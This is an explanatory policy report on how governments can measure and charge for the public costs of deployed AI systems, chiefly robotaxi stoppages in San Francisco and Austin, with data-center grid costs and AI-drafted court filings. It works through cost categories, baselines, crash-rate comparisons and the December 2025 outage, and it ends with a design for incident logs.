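# Measuring and charging for the public costs of deployed AI systems

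## What public costs AI systems create and who pays them now

The public costs of deployed AI systems are the money and staff time that public bodies spend because others have deployed AI. Cities pay some of these costs from their general budgets, for example when a fire crew has to deal with a driverless taxi stopped in the road. Court clerks spend time on others, and households pay through their electricity bills for equipment that serves data centers. Governments have long recovered similar costs from other industries through permit fees, taxes, utility rates and bonds. In 2026 California passed a law that penalizes robotaxi companies for blocking emergency crews, and regulators in Virginia ordered the state's largest utility to work out how to bill data centers for their own substations.

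The public costs of AI systems can fall on emergency services, electricity customers, courts and regulators. On December 20, 2025, San Francisco firefighters reached a burning electrical substation two minutes after the dispatch call and found a driverless taxi from Alphabet's Waymo blocking traffic. They had to spend time moving it so that other units could get in, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state utilities commission. In Virginia, Dominion Energy builds substations to meet demand from data centers, which run AI models and much other software, and has spread the cost across all its customers, as Aton (2026) reported in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. In a federal court, a man whose handwritten complaint had failed returned with a stack of AI-assisted filings, which clerks spent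 hours labeling and entering, according to Freiberger's *Lawyers Are No Longer Needed As People Use AI To Flood Courts*. In the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on driverless cars, legislative staff expected the Department of Motor Vehicles to spend a one-time sum of about $115,000 on writing the regulations.

### Four kinds of public cost

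Each of these cases is a different kind of public cost. Emergency response is the time of police, fire, ambulance and 911 crews. Staff time is the extra work of everyone else on a public payroll, such as court clerks, transit controllers and the people who answer a city's complaint line. Infrastructure means physical things, such as substations and power lines. Oversight means writing rules, holding hearings, reviewing permits and investigating failures. An analyst should count each hour of work under only one heading, because counting it twice would overstate the total cost. For example, the time a 911 dispatcher spends on hold with a robotaxi company counts as emergency response and should not be counted again as staff time.

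Local taxpayers pay for emergency response by default. In August 2026, California law did not require robotaxi companies to send anyone to the scene when a car crashed or blocked a road, as Conklin (2026) noted in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for the League of California Cities, which lobbies for the state's municipalities. The job could therefore fall to whichever officer or firefighter was there. The time it takes varies widely. In Austin, Texas, a police officer scanned a code on the side of a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance, spoke to the company and drove the car into a garage. By Waymo's count, the episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). In August 2025, a highway patrol officer near Redwood City, California, needed about half an hour to get into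 a driverless car stranded near a grass fire and move it, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

Passengers who fall asleep also prompt 911 calls. When a company's remote staff cannot wake a passenger, company protocols often require a call, and Austin dispatchers treat it as a possible heart attack if nobody can tell whether the passenger is breathing. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin recorded 99 of these "sleeper" calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to an emergency medical commander, and that only about 3 percent of such calls end with a trip to the hospital. One Los Angeles rider, who paid only his $8 fare, woke to find firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.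 Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says in the article that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving, and that a company loses much of its reason to fix a problem once somebody else has taken it on. At a March 2026 hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) noted that Waymo and city officials agree disabled cars depend too much on first responders to move them.

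Public agencies pay for the staff time they spend on AI systems, a cost that is easy to miss because each episode is small. San Francisco's transit controllers phone Waymo when a car stops where it should not, and those calls have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, according to city data that the magazine Fast Company obtained and Wilkins (2026) summarized in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*. In federal court, the person who sues pays a $405 filing fee, as The Decoder noted in its coverage of a study by the researchers Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, but the fee does not rise with the number of documents. Shah and Levy found that docket entries from people without lawyers, counted over the first 180 days of their cases, had risen 158 percent above the pre-AI average by 2025, TechSpot reported. How much of that rise AI caused is in dispute. Georgetown Law's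 *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to the study's use of AI-detection software and to its treatment of people without lawyers as a burden. Whatever AI's share of the rise, the public pays for the clerks, and the company whose chatbot drafted the papers pays nothing toward them.

Infrastructure costs, by contrast, usually reach the public through electricity bills. An explainer in Fortune (2026) gives the example of a data center 50 yards from an existing substation. The data center should clearly pay for the 50 yards of new line. But if the substation needs an upgrade, the new equipment belongs to the shared grid, and all customers will probably share the cost. Virginia regulators say that state residents have paid $2.8 billion since 2021 for transmission lines related to data centers, according to *Virginia mulls shifting major grid costs to data centers* (Aton,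 2026).

Virginia has begun to change who pays. On July 31, 2026, its State Corporation Commission ordered the utility Dominion to assign to new data centers and other very large customers the cost of the substations and lines that connect them to the grid, Utility Dive reported. The order does not settle who pays for projects further upstream or for new power plants. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, responded that the industry is committed to paying the full cost of the energy it uses.

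A Dominion substation is not strictly a public cost, because Dominion is an investor-owned company and its substations are not in any government's budget. Analysts still have good reason to include such equipment, since a public commission decides who pays for it and customers cannot decline the charge. But a table of costs should separate ratepayers' money from taxpayers' money, or a city will end up counting its residents' utility payments as its own spending.

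Each government pays for its own oversight work from its general budget, except where permit fees cover part of it. Oversight costs more than the $115,000 for California's new regulations. Representatives of the fire department, the emergency management department and two transport agencies also attended the March hearing in San Francisco. In July 2026 the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, and someone had to compile the incidents behind that letter. Agencies seldom record how many hours they spend on each company, and some of the work would continue whether or not any one company existed.

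### Public cost and external cost

An external cost is a cost of an activity that falls on a government or private people and that those responsible for the activity don't pay. During the San Francisco outage, SFMTA recorded a stalled Waymo that held up one transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The city paid the transit operator's wages for that time, so they were a public cost. If 50 passengers were aboard, they lost about 34 hours in total. Those hours are also an external cost, but they don't appear in any budget.

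Public costs and external costs overlap but are not the same. A public cost that nobody reimburses is also an external cost. If the company repays the city, the cost is still public because the city spent the money, but it is no longer external. An analyst who looks only at budgets will undercount the harm by missing losses such as passengers' time, but adding that time to a reimbursement claim would overstate what the city spent.

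### The instruments

A cost recovery fee charges the payer no more than the government spends because of that payer. Virginia's order applies the same principle to a utility, with the data center paying up front toward equipment that exists to serve it.

A corrective tax is set near the external cost of an activity, so that whoever does it takes that cost into account. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou.

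A fine penalizes breaking a rule, and its size need not match anyone's cost. SB 1246, the California bill on driverless cars, became law on September 30, 2026, according to the legislative tracker GovBuddy (2026). It penalizes companies whose vehicles block first responders during an emergency for more than 30 minutes, and the money goes to local governments. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported the same threshold. Because the fine doesn't cover shorter delays, it leaves a wide gap in cost recovery. A three-minute stop like the one in Austin would be far below California's threshold, and the highway patrol's half hour near Redwood City would be almost exactly at it.

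A levy is a compulsory charge on a class of companies, usually for a stated purpose, such as paying for the agency that supervises them. A performance bond is a third party's guarantee of a fixed sum that a government can claim if a company fails to meet an obligation. The bond raises no revenue in an ordinary year, but it ensures that money is available if the company cannot or will not pay.

### Why repaying the budget and correcting behavior differ

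In a hypothetical city, robotaxis stall 1,000 times a year. Each stall costs the city $150 in crew time and costs bus passengers and other drivers $450 in delay, so the external cost is $600 a stall. The company could prevent 400 of the stalls for $100 each by hiring more remote staff, and another 400 for $300 each by using its own retrieval crews. The last 200 would cost $900 each to prevent.

| Charge per stall | Stalls left | Company spends on prevention | Company pays the city | City's crew cost | Delay to others | Total cost |
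|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $0 | $0 | $150,000 | $450,000 | $600,000 |
| $150 (cost recovery fee) | 600 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $270,000 | $400,000 |
| $600 (corrective tax) | 200 | $160,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $280,000 |

The total excludes the payment to the city, which only moves money from one party to another. With the $150 fee the city breaks even, but 600 stalls a year continue because the company saves money by paying $150 instead of spending $300 on prevention. Bus passengers bear $270,000 of delay that neither the company nor the city counted. With a $600 fee, the company prevents every stall whose harm exceeds the cost of preventing it, and the other 200 still happen. That is the right result on these numbers, because preventing those 200 would cost $180,000 and avoid only $120,000 of harm.

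The tax also brings in $90,000 more than the city spends, so it is no longer cost recovery, and the law often treats cost recovery differently from charges that raise a surplus. The surplus doesn't reach the delayed passengers unless the city decides to spend it on them.

Both results depend on charging for each stall. If the city had fixed a flat permit fee of $150,000 in advance, the company would owe the same amount whatever it did, and all 1,000 stalls would continue.

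In practice, a city knows roughly what its crews cost, less about the value of delay, and almost nothing about what prevention would cost the company. If it sets the tax too high, the company will spend more on prevention than the harm is worth, or run fewer cars, and riders will lose a service they valued. A corrective tax should also account for external benefits, so it should be lower if robotaxis spare other people some crashes. The city's claim for crew time would stay the same. In remarks to Fast Company that Wilkins repeats, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that the benefits may outweigh the burdens but wants the burdens acknowledged.

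### Earlier arrivals, and the order of the work

Ride-hailing and shared scooters reached city streets before cities had charges for them. Uber and Lyft were carrying passengers in San Francisco by 2012. The state utilities commission took over their regulation the next year, and city voters did not approve a tax on the rides until 2019. Scooter companies left their vehicles on San Francisco's sidewalks in the spring of 2018, but the city controlled the sidewalks and had a permit program running by that autumn. City officials now cite the ride-hail history mainly when they argue for access to data. SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, asked the commission to reject industry claims that records of robotaxi "stoppage events" are confidential. These are cases where a robotaxi stands still in traffic beyond a set time. The agency wanted to avoid years of litigation over arguments that ride-hail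 companies have made for more than a decade. To set a charge per stop, a city needs to know how often the cars stop and for how long.

Before choosing a charge, an analyst has to decide which costs count by comparing them with what would have happened without the AI deployment. In an ordinary taxi, for example, the driver can often wake a sleeping passenger, so the city has no call to answer. The agency then has to record incidents and hours as they happen, because few people can reconstruct them a year later, and put a price on the hours and delays. Next it has to check the law, since a state may bar its cities from charging at all or limit them to recovering what they spent. Setting a permit fee, a charge per mile or an electricity tariff makes sense only after these steps. General-purpose AI is harder to charge for, because a clerk often cannot tell which company's model wrote a filing,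 or whether any model did. Proposals for levies on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have to deal with that problem. Bonds and insurance are for costs that have not yet occurred.

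## Deciding which costs to count

The cost of robotaxis to a city depends on what would have happened on its streets without them. For a single trip, this baseline is whatever the passenger would have done instead. If the passenger would have taken an Uber, the robotaxi's crashes and stoppages replace the human driver's crashes. If the passenger would have taken the bus, the bus still runs, so the robotaxi is an additional vehicle and every call about it is an extra one. The same is true if the passenger would have stayed at home, except that this passenger has gained a trip.

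Gross cost is what public bodies spend on incidents involving the fleet. Net cost is gross cost minus what they would have spent under the baseline. A city that wants repayment for its crews' time starts from gross cost. To set a corrective tax or decide whether to welcome robotaxis, it needs a net figure that also covers gains and losses outside its own budget.

### What a robotaxi trip replaces

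There is little direct evidence on robotaxis, so analysts mostly rely on surveys of Uber and Lyft riders. *Substitution or Complement?* (2025) cites a 2016 survey of 380 people in San Francisco, in which 33 percent of ride-hail trips replaced public transit. A later UC Davis study of three California regions, summarized by 48 Hills (2024), found that more than half of ride-hail trips replaced walking, cycling, carpooling or transit, or added new miles of driving.

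The best figures on Waymo's own riders come from email receipts. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed 268 established Uber customers who began using Waymo in late 2025. Their Uber trips fell 13.8 percent in a year, but Uber trips also fell 13.2 percent among customers in the same cities who never tried Waymo. The Waymo users' total ride-hail trips rose from 22.8 to 25.3 in six months, which suggests that many of their Waymo rides did not replace Uber rides. But these were unusually heavy users who chose to switch, and receipts cannot show whether a ride replaced a trip by bus or private car.

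### How often robotaxis crash

The main saving to weigh against stoppages is fewer crashes. The evidence for this saving is strong for Waymo but weak for other companies, because they publish little or nothing about their mileage.

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its benchmark for human drivers in the same places is 3.77, which makes Waymo's rate 82 percent lower. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo's rate is 0.01 and the benchmark is 0.21. The benchmark covers everyone who drives on surface streets in those areas, weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's researchers published the method, with results up to 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

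The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, ran its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Companies have had to report even scrapes, so only 22 percent of the 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles through 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent), and its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81 percent lower (68 to 89 percent). Its overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco.

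The two sources give different human crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. Part of the difference is geographic, since the IIHS team used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts it serves. Waymo also raised its benchmark to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. This adjustment is reasonable in safety research but wrong for a city budget, because unreported crashes take up no police time. Without it, Waymo's overall benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.6.

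Empty cars explain some of the gap in injuries. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the severity of driverless and human crashes and found that empty vehicles accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent difference. This hardly matters to a fire department, which avoids the call whether the robotaxi drove well or was empty. But an empty mile should count in the robotaxi's favor only if a human would otherwise have driven it.

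Critics also object to comparing robotaxis with the average driver, because that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If most robotaxi passengers would have taken an Uber, the fair comparison is with Uber drivers. Waymo says the public data on ride-hail crashes and mileage don't allow this comparison across a wide range of crash types. But *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that included Uber drivers in San Francisco, so the comparison has been possible in at least one city.

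Researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans calculated that Waymo's rate of serious crashes in New York was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire drivers (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). They based this on three Waymo crashes and 16 for-hire crashes. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), in one of the three, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when a Tesla hit the line of cars at 98 miles per hour. The researchers have since retracted the safety comparison, citing discrepancies in city data. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's early record encouraging, but still argues that Waymo should be compared with for-hire drivers. That is correct, at least for trips that replace a for-hire ride.

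Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's safety with that of human drivers. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data on them, and Waymo agrees that its mileage is too low for a statistically significant result. At the human rate in the IIHS data, average drivers would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's zero over that distance is only weak evidence that it is safer.

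More driving could reduce the safety gain from robotaxis. Whether they reduce crashes overall depends on what share of their miles replaces human driving. Waymo miscalculates when it argues that robotaxis would have to increase all driving by more than 80 percent before they caused a net rise in crashes. If every robotaxi trip replaced a bus ride, each mile would add crashes, however little total driving grew. On Waymo's injury figures, the fleet reduces crashes if more than 18 percent of its miles replace human driving. On the IIHS figures for all police-reportable crashes, the threshold is 32 percent. The ride-hail surveys suggest the share is closer to half, so Waymo probably does reduce crashes overall, though by less than a mile-for-mile comparison implies.

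### An example per million miles

The table below compares the hours of public staff time that robotaxis and human drivers require per million miles. The crash rates are from the IIHS study. Every figure marked "assumed" is a placeholder that a city should replace with a figure from its own records.

| Event | Staff-hours per event | Robotaxi events | Robotaxi hours | Human-driver events | Human-driver hours |
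|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police attend a crash | 3 (assumed) | 1.28 | 3.8 | 4.06 | 12.2 |
| Ambulance and fire crews attend an injury crash | 6 (assumed) | 0.28 | 1.7 | 1.49 | 8.9 |
| City staff deal with a stoppage | 1 (assumed) | 10 (assumed) | 10.0 | 0 (assumed) | 0 |
| Crews check on a sleeping passenger | 2 (assumed) | 6 (estimated from Austin) | 12.0 | 0 (assumed) | 0 |
| Total | | | 27.5 | | 21.1 |

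The estimate for sleeping passengers is a minimum, because it divides Austin's 99 calls by all 15.8 million miles Waymo had driven there by March 2026, several months after the count ended. The table also assumes that police attend every crash that a reasonable person would report, which overstates the saving somewhat. The zeros for human drivers understate it, since ordinary cars also break down and taxi passengers also fall asleep.

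On these numbers, the fleet takes up a gross 27.5 hours of city staff time per million miles. If every robotaxi mile replaced a human-driven one, the net increase would be 6.4 hours. So a fleet with 81 percent fewer injury crashes could still take up more of the city's time, because minor calls are so much more common than crashes. But the result is sensitive to the stoppage rate. With fewer than four stoppages per million miles instead of ten, the city would save staff time overall.

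The baseline matters just as much. If only half the miles replaced human driving, the net cost would be 17 hours, and if none did, it would be the full 27.5.

The company should be billed for only part of the gross figure. The Waymo was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. The researchers judged it the likely main contributor in only five crashes and a possible one in another five. Excluding the crash hours leaves 22 hours in the table to bill for, from stoppages and sleeping passengers.

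### Is a crew already on duty free?

A company could object that the firefighters were at work anyway, and in a narrow sense this is right. Suppose an engine and its crew cost a city $3 million a year and answer 3,000 calls in that time. The average cost of a call is $1,000, but the marginal cost (the extra spending that one more call causes) may be little more than the fuel.

But the city pays those crews to be available when something serious happens, and a crew dealing with a stalled car is not available. On a quiet afternoon, the loss may be close to nothing. Wilkins, citing city statements to Fast Company, reports that emergency managers called Waymo 31 times during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, and that one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. An hour of that person's time was worth far more than usual that day. If the number of calls keeps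 growing, the city will eventually need another crew, and the marginal cost will jump by the whole $3 million.

For routine incidents, applying an average hourly cost to the time spent is a fair compromise. Whatever rate a city chooses, it has to use the same one for the calls the cars cause and the crash calls they prevent. A company can't count on-duty crews as free when they move its cars and then claim credit for the crash calls it spared them, and a city that bills for stalls at full cost has to count the savings from avoided crashes too.

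### Transfers and payments already made

Some budget losses are transfers, in which one party loses what another gains. When a passenger switches from the bus to a robotaxi, the transit agency loses a fare and the passenger no longer pays it. That loss belongs in the agency's revenue forecast but not in a total of external costs, because it doesn't use up any of society's resources. Ride-hail drivers' lost earnings are harder to exclude, because the harm to a driver can be severe. But an analyst who counts them must also count what riders and companies gain from cheaper rides. It is better to argue for helping displaced drivers directly than to include their losses in the charge for stalled cars.

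Taxes and fines can also cause double counting. If a city has already received money from a state fine for a stoppage, or from a permit fee meant to cover emergency response, it should deduct that money before it reports a shortfall. It need not deduct general taxes. A robotaxi company's property tax pays for the same police protection as any other firm's, and nobody intended it to cover an unusual number of calls.

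Any fuel tax a vehicle pays should be deducted from the road costs it is charged for. The Institute for Progress' *Testimony* (2026), on a District of Columbia bill that would charge autonomous vehicles 15 cents a mile, puts the District's gasoline tax at about 1.4 cents a mile. Robotaxis run on electricity and don't pay that tax, so they have nothing to deduct. Still, the proposed charge is more than ten times what the driver of a gasoline car pays in gasoline tax.

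Crash counts can also involve double counting. Police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. The rates above count vehicles in crashes. This works for a small fleet, because keeping one car out of a collision usually prevents the collision. If robotaxis replaced most of a city's traffic, the same method would count many avoided crashes twice.

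### Should safety gains reduce the bill?

The Institute for Progress argues that a mileage tax on autonomous vehicles alone would discourage the safer technology, and that any such tax should apply equally to human-driven ride-hail trips. It partly relies on a study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles, which found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general. The think tank calls Swiss Re, the reinsurer behind the study, "reliably unbiased", although Waymo describes the work as a collaboration. Even so, the IIHS results are consistent with the study's finding.

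The benefit is much larger than the cost of emergency response, which favors the industry. If each injury crash avoided is worth an assumed $100,000, the 1.21 fewer injury crashes per million miles are worth $121,000. The 27.5 staff-hours of emergency response would cost only $5,500, even at an assumed $200 an hour. A tax of 15 cents a mile would raise $150,000 over the same distance, so emergency response alone could not justify it. According to Pombo (2026), in *Comment on the Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*, the council chairman sponsoring the tax in the District has a different reason for it, which is to discourage driving without passengers and roundabout routes.

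Koopman told Fast Company that robotaxis impose new kinds of burdens on other road users, ones "that are not there with human drivers". San Francisco's transportation agency came to a similar view in practice. After Waymo removed its in-car safety monitors in June 2024, complaints about unplanned stops rose and the agency created a new dispatch category for driverless cars. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument, replies that strange errors matter only in proportion to how often they happen, compared with the dangerous things humans do.

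That reply works for safety but not for deciding what to charge. Some complaints about robotaxis apply to human drivers too. A critic quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026) says that Waymos regularly pull into bike lanes for pickups, but so do Uber drivers, so much of that cost isn't additional. A stalled car with nobody in it is different, because human drivers who block the road usually clear the obstruction themselves or pay for a tow truck. When a police officer has to get in and move a robotaxi, the city is supplying labor that the driver used to supply. It's true that human drivers never get a bill for this, but only because they seldom leave the job to the city.

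Whether a benefit to one group cancels a cost to another depends on the decision being made. Economists often approve of a change if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. By that test, Waymo's safety gains count in full and are a strong reason to let it operate. But those gains don't compensate the people and agencies that bear the costs. Most of the people who avoid injury aren't the bus passengers stuck behind a stalled car, and the fire department saves only the hours it would have spent on crashes. Hospitals, which also save lives, still pay for the water they use. Waymo also already keeps part of the safety gain, since fewer claims should lower its insurance costs.

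The think tanks' case is strongest against charges per mile. A mileage tax on robotaxis alone raises the price of every trip, including trips that cause no problems, and may send some riders back to human drivers, who crash more. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, favors taking advantage of how easy it is to regulate a few fleets, but it too warns against charges that distort the choice between ways of traveling. A charge per stoppage has little of this problem, because a company can avoid the charge by preventing stoppages or clearing them itself. So a government should consider safety when it sets a mileage tax or decides how many robotaxis to allow, but it should not reduce the bill for a crew that spent half an hour moving a car because robotaxis are safer.

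### A checklist for the scope of a study

- Name the public body whose costs the study covers, and list costs to other agencies, ratepayers and private people separately.
- State what robotaxi trips replace, and give results for at least two baselines, one of which assumes that only some trips replace human driving.
- Compare crash rates with those of the drivers whom robotaxis would actually replace, where data exist, and count only the crashes that took up public staff time.
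- Report gross cost first, then show each saving on its own line.
- Use the same hourly cost for calls avoided as for calls caused.
- Leave transfers out of the total, and deduct any fee or fine that the company has already paid toward the same cost.
- Mark every assumed number, and work out how far it would have to move to turn a net cost into a saving.

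## Recording incidents and staff time

A city can replace the assumed stoppage rates and staff-hours used above only if its crews record how long each robotaxi delayed them. San Francisco tried to reconstruct those times for December 20, 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger service, asked how the stoppages had affected emergency crews. SFMTA replied on February 13, 2026, for itself and the fire, police and emergency management departments.

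### The outage of December 20, 2025

The Waymo that firefighters had to move at the substation was already in the way at 2:20 p.m. Waymo (2026) told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the outage. A Waymo treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can go before it proceeds. At about 5 p.m. these requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars sat at intersections until they got a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

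The worst delays began shortly before the suspension. Dispatchers sent an ambulance toward Natoma and 7th Streets at 5:14 p.m., but a disabled Waymo stopped it. City staff called Waymo's first-responder hotline at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. At 5:32 the fire department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city messaged robotaxi companies to keep their cars away. A Waymo blocked Grant Avenue and delayed one fire unit. A dispatcher who called about it was still on hold 21 minutes after the city's first message.

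The dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m., spending 2 hours and 36 minutes on them. One call lasted 53 minutes and the rest averaged about three and a half, so some callers may have given up. Mayor Daniel Lurie also called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

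SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked the city's transit vehicles, including the one that lost 41 minutes. The comparison with the previous Saturday measures how much the outage increased trouble with robotaxis. The outage would have jammed the streets even without them, and the comparison doesn't show how much worse they made it. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, up from the usual 2,785, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars.

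The city can document very little of this as staff time. If the ambulance had a crew of two and the transit vehicle had one operator, the hotline calls and the two delays add up to less than five staff-hours. This total excludes the time first responders spent moving cars, which the city has not published.

### Why the counts differ

Waymo and the city have published very different numbers for the same evening, mostly because they counted different things.

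| Count | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo | Cars that operated in the outage area for any time between noon and 11 p.m. |
| 1,593 | Waymo | Stops of two minutes or more in that area and period |
| At most 63 | Calculated from Waymo's figures | Stops that ended with somebody retrieving the car |
| 42 | SFMTA | Separate incidents that people reported, with a location, between 2 p.m. and midnight |
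| At least 4 | SFMTA | Incidents in which first responders recorded moving cars |
| 2 | Waymo | Cars that first responders moved, as far as the company knows |

Some officials have since mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA wrote that more than 1,500 Waymos had stalled, and the Office of Senator Dave Cortese put the number at about 1,500. But only 829 Waymos operated in the area, and each stopped about twice on average. Dividing the city's costs by 1,500 cars would give roughly half the true cost per car.

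The commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside help. Waymo objects that the count includes ordinary stops, such as waiting at a congested merge, and that only an expert reviewing each event could say whether the car really needed help. That is a fair reason not to treat all 1,593 events as obstructions. But the count also doesn't show how long each stop lasted, since a two-minute stop and a one-hour stop each count once. At two minutes each, the stops would add up to 53 vehicle-hours, and the true total could be far higher.

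Waymo says that more than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. That leaves at most 63 retrievals, although SFCTA reported "at least 63". Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the flow of traffic, so not all of them had to be cleared from the road.

The difference over first responders is harder to resolve. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, testified that police had to help at at least four intersections, according to Briefly's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. She included cases where officers called the company or a tow truck, while Waymo counted only cars that first responders took out of self-driving mode and moved themselves. But SFMTA's figure also refers to relocating cars, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap. To resolve it, the city and the company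 would have to compare their records car by car.

Press accounts can add errors. Wilkins wrote that the 31 hotline calls went unanswered, but the city told the commission that its staff spent most of the call time on hold.

The city's count of 42 incidents is almost certainly too low. SFMTA left out general complaints that gave no location and counted several calls about one event as a single incident. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one car. Transit operators reported only three incidents, although seven involved transit vehicles, and controllers described others that nobody wrote down. SFMTA calls the transit interruptions "very significantly undercounted", because its employees put running the service ahead of paperwork. Waymo logged about 38 stops for each incident the city counted.

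### Dispatch codes and dashboards

San Francisco's fire crews used to describe their encounters with driverless cars in memos. In one memo (San Francisco Fire Department, 2023), an officer wrote that a Cruise car had stopped on the crew's hose line while they were putting out a fire on the sidewalk. The officer spoke to the company through the car's intercom, and staff moved the car "after an additional 5 minutes". The officer recorded the place, the company and how the episode ended, but an analyst would still have to work out when the five minutes began and how many firefighters were held up, and repeat this for every other memo.

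A dispatch code, such as San Francisco's "Driverless Car Incidents", lets an analyst count incidents by month and find the associated calls without reading every entry. But it only captures events that reach a dispatcher, so it misses cases such as an officer waving a robotaxi through an intersection without reporting it by radio.

Texas bars cities from regulating self-driving cars, but cities can still record incidents involving them. In Austin, transportation staff compile reports from other city departments and from residents who contact the 311 service line, and they update a public dashboard each Monday, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*. The city warns that it does not validate the reports and may miss some incidents, and it leaves out those that people post only on social media.

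The Dallas Observer (2026) reported that the dashboard listed 31 incidents for the early months of 2026, including two in which cars failed to stop for school buses. That seems low, since calls about sleeping passengers alone averaged 11 a month in Waymo's first nine months in Austin, for a total of 99. The dashboard helps show what kinds of trouble occur, but a city should not estimate its budget by multiplying the dashboard's total by an hourly cost. A rising total may also mean only that more people have learned where to complain.

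### What a log entry needs

Crews will only keep a log if it takes little effort. Dispatch software can fill in the incident number, location and most of the timestamps, and the crew can choose the rest from short lists.

| Field | What to record | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Times | First notice, crew's arrival, call to the company, company's answer, request for a field team, road clear | Separates time on hold from time on scene |
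| Staff | Number of people in each role, and minutes for each | Allows a different hourly rate for each role |
| Operator and vehicle | Company, number of cars, license plate or fleet number | Identifies whom to bill and allows checks against company records |
| Cause | What the crew saw, with "unknown" as an option | Separates a faulty car from a sleeping passenger or a blocked road |
| Ending | Car drove on, company moved it remotely, first responder moved it, company crew or tow truck took it | Separates city labor from company labor |
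| Effect on others | Which ambulance, fire engine or bus waited, and for how long | Measures delay separately from the crew's own time |
| Dispatch number | The number of the original call | Prevents two departments from counting one event twice |

Each person's staff time should be counted from when they turn from other work to the robotaxi until they are free again. Suppose the crew on the hose line had four members. If all four had to stop for five minutes, the robotaxi took up 20 staff-minutes, but if the other three kept fighting the fire while the officer talked to Cruise, it took up only five. A log entry that reads only "five minutes, one engine" would fit either case.

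Recording when the company answers also helps a city enforce the law. California requires robotaxi companies to answer calls to their emergency lines within 30 seconds. SB 1246's penalty for long obstructions is timed from when an emergency official requests a company technician, so the log needs to include that time too. In the December ambulance case, 27 minutes passed between the first call and the second. The new penalty applies after 30 minutes, so in a similar case a small error in the log could affect whether the company owed it.

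An incident's cost can depend greatly on how it ends. San Francisco's firefighters usually begin with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car. If remote staff can't move the car, they may release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. Police and firefighters have moved many stalled cars using the controls inside, but vehicles built without a steering wheel need a tow, as SFMTA warned in *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A city that expects such vehicles should start recording now whether each car has controls, so that it can later compare how long incidents take with and without them.

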